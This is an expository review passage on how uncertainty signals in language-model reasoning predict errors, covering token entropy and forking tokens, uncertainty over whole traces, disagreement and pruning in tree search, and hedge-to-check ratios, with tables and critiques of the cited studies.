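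The savings are smallest around the largest forks. Smoothing helped around forks that moved at least 10% of the probability, but not around those that moved at least 15%, and it made the estimates slightly worse around those that moved at least 20%. Pooling probably blurs a large jump unless the method places the boundary exactly right. With 30 samples, widening the spacing from 4 tokens to 16 also more than doubled the error near forks, and at 16 the method was effectively missing the fork. The experiments used fairly short continuations, of at most 1,536 tokens for the reasoning model, so they don't show how forks behave in traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

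### A choice of words is not always a fork

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead use the entropy of the next token, which they can get from a single run. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens in a trace have high entropy, and named them "forking tokens" because they often lead to different branches. The name conflates having high entropy, which means the model could easily have written something else, with being a fork, which means that writing something else would have changed the answer.

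Suppose the model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus", and the answer distribution is the same after either word. The token's entropy is 0.69 nats, but the choice has no effect on the answer. We can measure the effect by how much learning the token reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average:

I = H(o_t) − Σ_w p(w) H(o_{t,w})

The mutual information between token and answer is zero for "so" and "thus". For the years 2024 and 2021 in the example above, it is 0.680 − 0.325 = 0.355 nats, out of a token entropy of 0.673 nats. It cannot exceed the token's entropy, so high entropy is necessary for a large average effect, but not sufficient.

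Low entropy doesn't rule out a fork either. A token with one alternative at 5% probability has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, which limits its average effect. But the answer may change completely in the one run in twenty that takes the alternative.

Several studies confirm that most high-entropy tokens don't mark a change of plan. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled the tokens that plan the next part of a solution. Most of these had high entropy, but they made up fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens. Many of the rest only varied the phrasing. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, had the same problem with a model that matches figures in company reports. The high-entropy tokens included choices such as "company" or "company's", so they replaced candidate tokens and checked whether the text that followed changed.

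Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split token entropy into parts. They drew up a list of 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "thus", plus formatting tokens. If s is the total probability of the tokens on this list, then

H = H_b(s) + s H_list + (1 − s) H_content

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token comes from the list. H_list is the entropy among the tokens on the list, and H_content is the entropy among all the others. Say the model has a 50% chance of writing a connective, with four equally likely candidates, and only one possible token otherwise. The entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0, or 1.39 nats. At another position, the model will write either 8 or 9, with equal probability. The entropy there is 0.69 nats, half as much, even though this is the choice that could change the answer.

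Connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in models trained on mathematics or distilled from reasoning models, compared with 19% to 24% in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. We can't simply discard these tokens, because a model may go back to check its work after "wait" but continue after "thus". In one distilled reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content word after it. Some of that information may reflect only grammar, though, and the measurement doesn't cover effects on the final answer.

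*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in earlier work on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty. A plausible selection is also easily mistaken for a useful one, as an experiment by Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) shows. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, they looked for the best single point from which to branch into new paths. On the 2024 AIME problems, 83% of their chosen points came during or right after a key step, which seems to support the method.

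But their rule, as printed, branches at the most predictable tokens, although they meant it to branch where the model is least confident. It scores each position by the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens and branches where the score is lowest. If the ten tokens are equally likely, the average is −2.3. If one has a probability of 99.1% and the others 0.1% each, the average is −6.2, so the rule favors the second case. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy was 86.0% whether they branched at the lowest score, the highest score or the highest entropy.

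### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

A token's entropy is a weak indicator of whether that token matters, but how entropy changes over a whole trace might still predict error. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested this on five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. At every token they computed the entropy, the variance p(1 − p) of the chosen token, and a measure of how sensitive the token's probability is to small changes in the model's weights. They did this for both the next token and the model's eventual answer.

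They then summarised each of these six series with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, it was 0.799 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the smaller models, which is close to guessing.

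Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less steeply. (One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses the slopes, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both give them as described here.) The decline was closer to a straight line in right traces for some models and in wrong traces for others. The most interesting exception was the sensitivity measure for the eventual answer, which was lower when the answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as the model taking poorly supported steps towards an answer that was familiar from its training data.

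The prediction also worked early in the trace, with an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K for the best model using only the first 300 tokens. But grade-school problems need only short solutions, so 300 tokens may be most of the trace for a model without reasoning training. Grünefeld and colleagues compare their method with Self-Certainty, a score that needs no training and measures how far each token distribution is from uniform. Self-Certainty had an AUROC of 0.491 to 0.728 on GSM8K. Their regression had the advantage of learning from right and wrong answers on the same dataset, and an operator would need to label similar questions to get the same advantage.

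In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) found a similar pattern in longer traces. They averaged token entropy over each paragraph of reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems. In correct traces it fluctuated at first and then declined smoothly to nearly zero, while in wrong traces it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. They also tried choosing, from five traces, the one with the fewest sharp jumps between paragraphs. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model to 53%, from an average of 40%, while choosing the trace with the lowest entropy gave 48%. Qwen3-8B improved only from 67% to 69%.

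Like Li and colleagues' count of divergent tokens, this count of jumps isn't adjusted for length, so some of its success may come from favouring shorter traces.

### Failures that commit early

An average over many traces can hide different kinds of failure. A model might settle on a wrong approach in its first few hundred tokens and then carry it out confidently, or it might remain unsure to the end. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call the first committed failure and the second persistent uncertainty.

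They predicted failure from ten simple statistics of the token probabilities, such as the mean and maximum entropy. They calculated these over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace up to the final answer. They measured how well the predictions picked out failures using the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 for a perfect predictor and roughly the failure rate for a random one. When an early window predicted failure better than the full trace, they labelled the failures "committed" and called the end of the best window the "commitment point". When the full trace did best, they labelled the failures "persistent".

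The test covered eight models on mathematics, science and programming, giving 23 combinations with one model's results split by difficulty. Fourteen combinations were committed and nine were persistent. The same model could fall into both groups. GPT-4o's failures, for example, were persistent on competition mathematics but weakly committed on graduate-level science questions.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 14 committed cases all had a better early window by definition. Choosing the best of several windows also favours the early ones. If six windows and the full trace were equally informative and differed only by chance, the best of the six would beat the full trace about six times in seven. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020), and only a few individual results,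 including those of Gemma 4 31B on programming and Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, were clearly above zero.

The commitment point is the window at which token statistics best predict failure across a whole dataset, so it doesn't directly measure when a model settles on an answer in an individual trace. Resampling from each position, or forcing an early answer as Scalena and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring that.

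If a model commits to the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement should be a poor warning sign, and uncertainty within a single trace should be more useful. Thoria and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions with 15 samples each. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78 for all three models, versus about 0.42 for token statistics. Combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for the one model with committed failures and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with persistent uncertainty. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but there were too few failures to be sure that any of the three gains was real.

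### Becoming certain and becoming correct

All of these signals rely on the assumption that a model gets closer to the truth as its uncertainty falls. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5, and the next step of reasoning changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The entropy of the answer distribution falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, whichever answer becomes more likely. The fall in entropy shows that the model has settled on an answer but not whether that answer is true.

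Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what would have to hold for falling entropy to indicate progress. Write p_k for the probability of the true answer after step k. The assumption is that, among the steps that reduce the entropy of the answer distribution,

E[ln(p_k / p_{k−1})] > 0

When the model becomes more certain, the log-probability of the true answer rises on average, though it can still fall at individual steps.

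In the example, the logarithm changes by +0.64 if the model moves towards the truth and by −2.30 if it moves away. If both happen equally often, the average change is −0.83, so the assumption fails even though entropy falls every time. It would hold only if the model moved towards the truth at least 78% of the time. Raising the average probability of the true answer is not enough. A model that moved towards the truth 70% of the time would raise that average from 0.5 to 0.68, but the average logarithm would still fall.

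The answer distribution before a step is the average of the distributions after it, weighted by the chance of each possible step. So for any one question, the probability of the true answer can't rise on average over the steps that a model might write. Reasoning can still help, because the starting distribution already reflects the reasoning that the model is about to do. The model may become more certain either when it moves towards the truth or when it moves away from it.

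Suppose the favoured answer starts with a probability of 0.8. The next step raises this to 0.95 two times in three and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise, so the average stays at 0.8. Entropy falls only when the favoured answer becomes more probable, which moves the model further from the truth if that answer is false. The entropy curve looks the same whether the answer is true or false, so to interpret it we need to know whether the model usually favours the right answer on questions of this kind.

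Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly, because estimating the average at every step would have taken too much computation. They took one trace per question, stopped at regular points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. They then calculated the correlation across these points between the entropy of the answers and the negative log-probability of the true answer. A positive value means the model tended to become more correct as it became more certain. They tested sixteen models on four datasets. Here are the average correlations for the six models they tested both before and after instruction tuning, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder algebra problems (MATH).

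| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |

Tuning raised the correlation in all twelve comparisons on this dataset, and in eleven of twelve on the other two datasets. Even without tuning, the Qwen base models already showed a strong correlation on easy problems. On MATH, the correlation was weaker for all six tuned models and near zero for the two with 3 billion parameters.

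Much of this pattern may come from accuracy alone. Entropy usually falls as a trace settles on an answer. The negative log-probability of the true answer usually falls too if the trace settles on the right answer, giving a correlation close to 1, but rises if it settles on a wrong one, giving a correlation close to −1. A model that settled on the right answer 85% of the time would average about 0.7. We would therefore expect training to raise the correlation simply by making right answers more common, and harder problems to lower it. Accuracy may also explain much of the change that Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues saw when they trained the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked solutions and its correlation rose from negative to positive.

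The order of the text matters. Shuffling the tokens of each partial trace lowered the correlation on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.02 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and to around zero or below for three others. The correlation therefore cannot come only from traces getting longer.

That DeepSeek model also had the lowest correlation of all sixteen on MATH, at −0.77. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities, but for a reasoning model, their limit of 600 tokens per generation is a likelier explanation. Many of its continuations would have hit that limit before reaching an answer, and the experiment grouped these into a single "no answer" category. If most continuations fall into that category, the entropy is low and the true answer gets almost no probability, even if the model would have reached it with more tokens.

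## Disagreement inside a search tree

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forking points by resampling from every position in a finished trace. A tree search instead branches while the model is still reasoning. It has the model write several possible next steps, rates them, and continues from the highest-rated ones.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced the best-known version, which repeats four operations:

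1. From each partial solution, the model proposes several next steps.
2. The model rates how promising each extended solution looks.
3. A search program keeps some of the extended solutions and prunes (discards) the rest.
4. The program extends the ones it kept, or backtracks to an earlier one, until a path reaches an answer.

The language model has no overview of the tree. As Sharon (2026) explains in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, the search program keeps track of the branches, and each request to the model has to include the whole partial solution.

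One of the original tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic, using each once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The first step replaces two of them with a single result, leaving three numbers.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

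The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Yao and colleagues sampled three ratings for each set and kept the five best partial solutions at each level. If the ratings are accurate, the search drops the third row. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. From 6, 9 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 also leaves 4 and 6. Both paths reach (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and differ only in the order of the subtractions, so counting them as two votes would count one solution twice.

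GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles this way in 2023, compared with 4% when it wrote a single chain of thought. Reasoning models had not yet begun to try several approaches within one trace. A program can check any proposed solution to the game, so Yao and colleagues didn't need agreement between paths to tell whether a search had succeeded.

### Steps, ratings and leaves

Disagreement can appear in several parts of a search tree. Sibling steps, the candidate next steps from the same partial solution, may be nearly identical or quite different. Repeated ratings of the same partial solution may vary. The leaves, the finished paths at the ends of the branches, may give different answers.

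When sibling steps differ, the model has several ways to continue, all of which may be right. Variation in the ratings is evidence about the evaluator, which may be a different model from the one that writes the steps. Disagreement among leaves most resembles disagreement among sampled answers, but the leaves also depend on how the search proposed and pruned earlier steps.

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues had the model list several next steps in one response, which Sharon distinguishes from sampling one step at a time. The variety in such a list doesn't measure how often the model would choose each step. A model that would start with 13 − 9 in nine samples out of ten may still list five different steps when asked for five, so the list can make it look more uncertain than it is. A list can also make a model look more certain than it is, because tuned models tend to fill such lists with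 a few likely ideas.

### When pruning creates agreement

Suppose a model writes ten first steps, of which four lead to answer X and six to answer Y. Independent paths would give X about 40% of the time. If the evaluator gives low ratings to all six steps that lead to Y, the search prunes them and all the remaining leaves agree on X, even though the model's vote share for X across independent paths is still about 40%.

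Write P(a) for the chance that the model reaches answer a without pruning, and s_a for the chance that a path heading for a survives. If all surviving paths produce equally many leaves, the expected share of leaves that give a is roughly

P(a) s_a / Σ_b P(b) s_b

In the example, s_X is 1 and s_Y is 0. Even if one in five paths to Y survived, X would get 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%, of the leaves.

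The effect is strongest in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each level and never returns to the others. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a low-rated branch, but it visits high-rated branches more often, so its leaf counts also depend on the ratings.

If the evaluator was right to remove Y, the search has improved on a majority vote, but an operator can't tell this from the leaves. To get a vote share for comparison, the operator can sample fresh paths from the original question with the same model, prompt and temperature, and let all of them finish. If X appears in 40% of these paths and in every leaf of the tree, the search produced the rest of the agreement. A gap this large takes few samples to notice, since five independent paths would all give X only about 1% of the time. These samples don't establish whether the evaluator was right to prefer X, but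 the operator can test its reliability on questions with known answers.

Evaluators sometimes discard good paths. In crossword tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 rated some correct but rare words as impossible. Turning off pruning made the results worse overall, but the search then found solutions to three puzzles, out of 20, that it had missed with pruning on.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes complete solutions independently, with no pruning. Two 7-billion-parameter models wrote the solutions. The evaluator was either a value model, trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, or a process reward model, trained to rate individual steps.

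The measure was the share of problems with at least one right path. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced one path, but trailed it by about 5 points when each produced 32. On the harder MATH problems, the search ended nearly 30 points behind. More paths gave repeated sampling more chances to find the answer, while the search kept pruning right paths.

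In 77% to 89% of failed searches with a value model, the search found partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, then discarded them all. Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 4 times on grade-school problems and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as valid if any completion was right. This test is generous because a path with only a 5% chance of success passes 56% of the time with 16 attempts, so some of the discarded paths were unlikely to succeed. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the surviving leaves agreed with each other, so we don't know how often they all gave the same wrong answer after pruning.

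### When the evaluator is unsure

A rating is an uncertain estimate, and the search might make fewer mistakes if it took this uncertainty into account. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* with Monte Carlo dropout, which rates the same step several times, each time with random parts of the evaluator's network switched off. If the ratings vary widely, the evaluator probably saw few similar steps in training.

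In one search on a MATH problem, the evaluator rated a step with a calculation error 0.85 and a correct step 0.76. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step (a standard deviation of 0.18) and 0.001 for the correct one (a standard deviation of 0.03). The wrong step's lead of 0.09 was only half the standard deviation of its own rating. Tests on 50 problems showed the same general pattern, with ratings varying more when the evaluator judged traces from a model unlike those it had learned from.

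Song and colleagues also prove that if a search relies on single ratings, and some steps fall outside the evaluator's training data, the expected loss of accuracy grows in proportion to the number of steps T. If the search averages an increasing number of ratings at each step, the expected loss grows only as √(T ln T).

The proof assumes that the average rating is correct. Its selection rule also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't change which candidate is selected, and all the benefit comes from averaging. More ratings don't correct an evaluator that consistently overrates the same mistake, just as more samples don't correct a model that favours a wrong answer.

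It is also unclear what a search should do with an uncertain rating. Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, treat uncertainty as a reason to avoid a branch. They sample responses at 20 temperature settings and rank partial solutions by the average of the resulting values divided by their variance. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the success rate on 100 Game of 24 problems from 56% to 65%.

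The formula can give a higher score to a branch that the evaluator consistently rates as bad than to one it usually rates as good. A partial solution with an average value of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 scores 20, while one with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09 scores only 10. If all the values are identical, the variance is zero and the score is undefined. The search succeeded in only nine more games, some of which could be chance, and this improvement does not show that the variance identified errors.

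Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, take nearly the opposite approach and give uncertain branches a chance of being kept. Their value model produces a range of plausible values for each partial solution, and the range is wider when the training data included few similar examples. The search draws one value at random from each range, keeps the candidate with the highest draw, and repeats until it has enough candidates. It will therefore sometimes keep a partial solution with a low average but a wide range.

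Here are the percentages of grade-school problems for which each method found at least one right path.

| Method | 1 path | 8 paths | 16 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no pruning | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with ordinary ratings | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertain ratings | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

Allowing for uncertainty lowered the score by 7.6 points when the search could return only one path. With 16 paths it raised the score by 4.7 points, but that only brought the search level with repeated sampling. A simpler rule, which ranked candidates by their average value plus one standard deviation, did worse than ignoring uncertainty. The method also helped little on the MATH problems, where the value model was already poor, and Yu and colleagues point out that a rating with low uncertainty can still be wrong. An uncertain rating is a good reason to rate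 the step again or keep it for longer, but it isn't evidence that the step is wrong.

### What spread among siblings indicates

Searches usually give every step the same number of children, even when the children are nearly identical. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, use the spread among sibling steps to decide how many to explore. They turn each step into a vector and calculate the dispersion

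U = [2 / (B(B − 1))] Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

where B is the number of siblings and e_i is the vector for step i. This is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If three siblings have cosines of 0.98, 0.62 and 0.60, the dispersion is (0.02 + 0.38 + 0.40)/3, or 0.27. If they are three rewordings of one step, with all cosines at 0.98, it is 0.02.

Huang and colleagues first ran a wide beam search with Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems. Most pairs of continuations from the same partial solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95. More similar continuations reached fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation close to −0.5. Similar siblings also tended to have continuations that resembled each other, so the search can estimate how repetitive a branch will be before exploring it.

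The link between siblings and final answers is weaker than this may suggest, because it depends on two imperfect correlations. If similarity among siblings had a correlation of 0.5 with similarity among continuations, and similarity among continuations had a correlation of −0.5 with the number of answers, the correlation between sibling similarity and the number of answers could be anywhere from −1 to 0.5.

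The pilot study also found that steps with more dispersed siblings had higher accuracy downstream. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that disagreement is a warning sign, because the two measures compare different things. Disagreement among final answers is usually used to compare questions, and if a model gives many different answers to one question, that question is probably hard for it. Sibling dispersion is used to compare places within a search where the program could spend its next few attempts.

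Suppose every continuation from a step has a 40% chance of being right. Four copies of one continuation include a right answer 40% of the time, while four independent continuations include one 87% of the time. The search still needs a rating or a vote to pick out the right one, but four copies give it no alternatives. High dispersion therefore marks a step where exploring can help, though it may only mean that the problem has several valid methods. Low dispersion doesn't show that the siblings are right, since they may all contain the same mistake. The accuracy result comes from one model on easy problems, and doesn't show that dispersion caused the improvement.

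Huang and colleagues support the idea with a bound on the number of samples a search needs to estimate the entropy of the final answer that remains, on average, after the next step. To get within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ [2 min(L²U, R²/4)/ε² + 2R/(3ε)] ln(2/δ)

R is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and L limits how quickly the remaining entropy can change between steps with similar vectors. With two possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 nats and 95% confidence, the bound is 106 samples at high dispersion and falls to 18 as dispersion approaches zero.

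The argument fails if similar steps can lead to very different answers. "The total is 8" and "the total is 9" may have almost the same vector, but the difference could decide the final answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover steps that differ in a single digit or sign. They also note that this entropy doesn't measure correctness.

During the search, a step normally gets four candidates, each of which gets four children. When dispersion is low, the program keeps only the two highest-rated candidates and gives each two children. This cuts the number of continuations from as many as 16 to 4. The table shows results on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens per question.

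| Model and search | Tokens, full budget | Tokens, adjusted budget | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, beam | 11,900 | 8,270 | 57.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Monte Carlo | 21,650 | 11,020 | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam | 10,050 | 7,520 | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo | 134,470 | 14,120 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, beam | 37,980 | 22,760 | 68.0% | 67.0% |

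The headline saving of 90% comes from the fourth row, where the full search was unusually wasteful. When the same search was guided by a process reward model instead of the model's own token probabilities, the saving was 35%. Most of the other savings in the table were between 25% and 50%, with little change in accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.0% while it used about a fifth fewer tokens. Accuracy may have risen because the final answer comes from a vote among the surviving paths, and cutting branches changes which paths are counted.

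These results show that searches waste a lot of computation, but not that dispersion is the best way to decide where to cut it. On grade-school problems, accuracy stayed nearly flat as Huang and colleagues raised the threshold and gave more steps the smaller budget, so much of the full budget may have been unnecessary at every step. A comparison with equally large cuts at random steps would help show whether choosing steps by dispersion makes a difference.

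The search's dispersion score would also make a poor confidence score, because the program rescales dispersion at each expansion so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. A step can therefore score 1 on an easy question merely because its siblings vary slightly more than those of other steps in the same search.

### Can a tree detect errors?

There is very little evidence on whether disagreement among a search tree's leaves warns of error. Most research on search trees measures whether they find more right answers or use fewer tokens. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the question most directly, using trees without pruning.

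Wei and colleagues' method branches where the next token has high entropy and the model's attention pattern suggests that the token matters. There, it follows each of the most probable tokens separately. Once the tree has 20 branches, the model finishes them by ordinary sampling. Wei and colleagues then compute the entropy of the 20 final answers and compare it with that of 20 independent samples.

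Nothing is pruned, but the leaves still aren't distributed like independent samples. If one token has a probability of 70% and another 30%, a two-way branch gives each one path, while independent sampling would choose the first more than twice as often. Weighting each leaf by the probabilities of the tokens chosen at its branches would correct this, as Bigelow and colleagues do when they calculate the answer distribution, but Wei and colleagues don't describe doing so.

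Here are the AUROC values for the tree, followed by those for independent samples.

| Model | MATH-500 | SciBench | GPQA main | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.840 / 0.806 | 0.785 / 0.787 | 0.590 / 0.586 | 0.638 / 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.861 / 0.859 | 0.751 / 0.737 | 0.622 / 0.635 | 0.696 / 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.751 / 0.751 | 0.767 / 0.765 | 0.636 / 0.672 | 0.684 / 0.649 |

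The tree did better in eight comparisons, worse in three and the same in one, with an average gain of only 0.007. For the largest model, it was 0.035 ahead on GPQA Diamond and 0.036 behind on the main GPQA set. Since Diamond is a subset of the main set, this reversal suggests differences of this size are mostly noise. The leaves contain about as much information about error as the same number of ordinary samples.

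Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, asked more broadly whether common uncertainty scores measure what a search needs. They built large trees by rewording questions and sampling at several temperatures, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each node, they used many samples to estimate several kinds of uncertainty, then compared these estimates with six scores, including semantic entropy and stated confidence. Most scores tracked the spread of the answers better than they tracked what the study calls correctness uncertainty.

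That result is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. Guo and colleagues define correctness uncertainty as the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong. This entropy is 0.33 nats whether a model is right 10% or 90% of the time, so even a perfect error detector could correlate poorly with it. The same symmetry may explain why correctness uncertainty correlated poorly with accuracy, a finding that surprised the researchers and that they attributed to poor calibration.

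The direct comparison of the uncertainty scores with accuracy is more useful. Most scores tended to be higher where accuracy was lower. Scores based on token probabilities, including semantic entropy, did well on mathematics, common-sense and trivia questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, asking the model to judge or state its confidence worked better.

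## Doubt written into a single trace

Sampling ten paths or growing a search tree multiplies the computation needed for an answer, and a single path from a reasoning model can already take thousands of tokens. Looking for signs of doubt in one trace takes less computation. An operator can count hedges ("maybe", "not sure") and self-checks ("let me verify"), measure the trace's length, or ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. These methods don't need token probabilities, which companies that sell reasoning models usually hide. A word like "maybe" could also predict error whether or not it reflects the model's internal confidence.

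### Hedges and checks

Hedges aren't necessarily a bad sign, because the model may go on to settle its doubts. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore compare hedging with checking:

ratio = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedging expressions in the trace and v is the number of expressions that signal a check. Four hedges with three checks score 1, and four hedges with no checks score 4. A trace without hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains.

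Models hedge in different words, so Pandey and colleagues made separate lists of phrases for each model. They first asked several language models for words that signal doubt or checking, and kept the words that most of the models repeatedly gave. They then took 90 traces from each model under test and collected phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least nine of those traces. They added a phrase to a list if its vector was clearly closer to one group of starting words than to the other. The method needs no answer key, but the researchers set each model's cut-offs by inspection.

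They tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. Of 5,455 traces, 25.4% had no hedges, and 96.1% of those gave the right answer. Overall accuracy was about 80.5%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time. A hedge is therefore only a weak sign of a wrong answer, though having none is a strong sign that the answer is right.

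The share of traces without hedges varied widely between models. For the last three models in the table, users see only a summary of the reasoning.

| Model | Traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
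| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Claude and Grok produced 60% of the traces without hedges. If they were also more accurate than the other models in general, the 96% partly reflects which models rarely hedge.

Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 wrong answers among these traces by hand. They attributed 30 to grading or faulty answer keys, 16 to ambiguous questions and only 8 to the model. Counting only those 8 as errors would raise accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they reviewed only the answers that graders had marked wrong, and a faulty key can also cause a wrong answer to be marked right. Some of the errors in hedged traces must also come from grading, faulty keys or ambiguous questions. The unadjusted 96.1% is therefore the better figure to compare with the accuracy of hedged traces.

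To get a score that ranks every answer, they put the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and added them. Here are the average AUROC values, with semantic entropy calculated from ten samples.

| Score | Paths needed | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio and stated confidence | 1 | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
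| Ratio alone | 1 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Length alone | 1 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The combined score beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, with about a tenth of the computation. The ratio alone beat semantic entropy by only 0.010 on average, so most of the lead comes from adding stated confidence. Semantic entropy might have improved with the same addition, as vote share did in Del and colleagues' experiments. The combined score and semantic entropy tied on accuracy when a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. The combined score's small lead over length plus stated confidence could be due to chance.

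On compressed summaries, the ratio's AUROC averaged 0.76 for Claude and Grok, about the same as on full traces, but only 0.66 for Gemini. Pandey and colleagues explain that Gemini's summaries had too few recurring phrases to build good lists from. Gemini also had the loosest cut-off for hedges, so its list may have included ordinary phrases, which would explain why 768 of its 775 summaries contained a "hedge". On BIG-Bench Hard, the length of Gemini's summaries was a much better signal than the ratio (0.827 versus 0.645).

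Pandey and colleagues also tried a rule for declining to answer. The system accepts any trace without hedges unless it comes from Gemini. It accepts the remaining traces only if their combined score is above average. It answered 71% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right. These figures imply that about 58% of the answers it withheld were also right.

The method depends on a model's writing style. A prompt that told the model not to hedge would lower the ratio without making any answer more accurate, and Pandey and colleagues did not measure this effect. They also tested only multiple-choice questions.

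### Hedge counts and trace length

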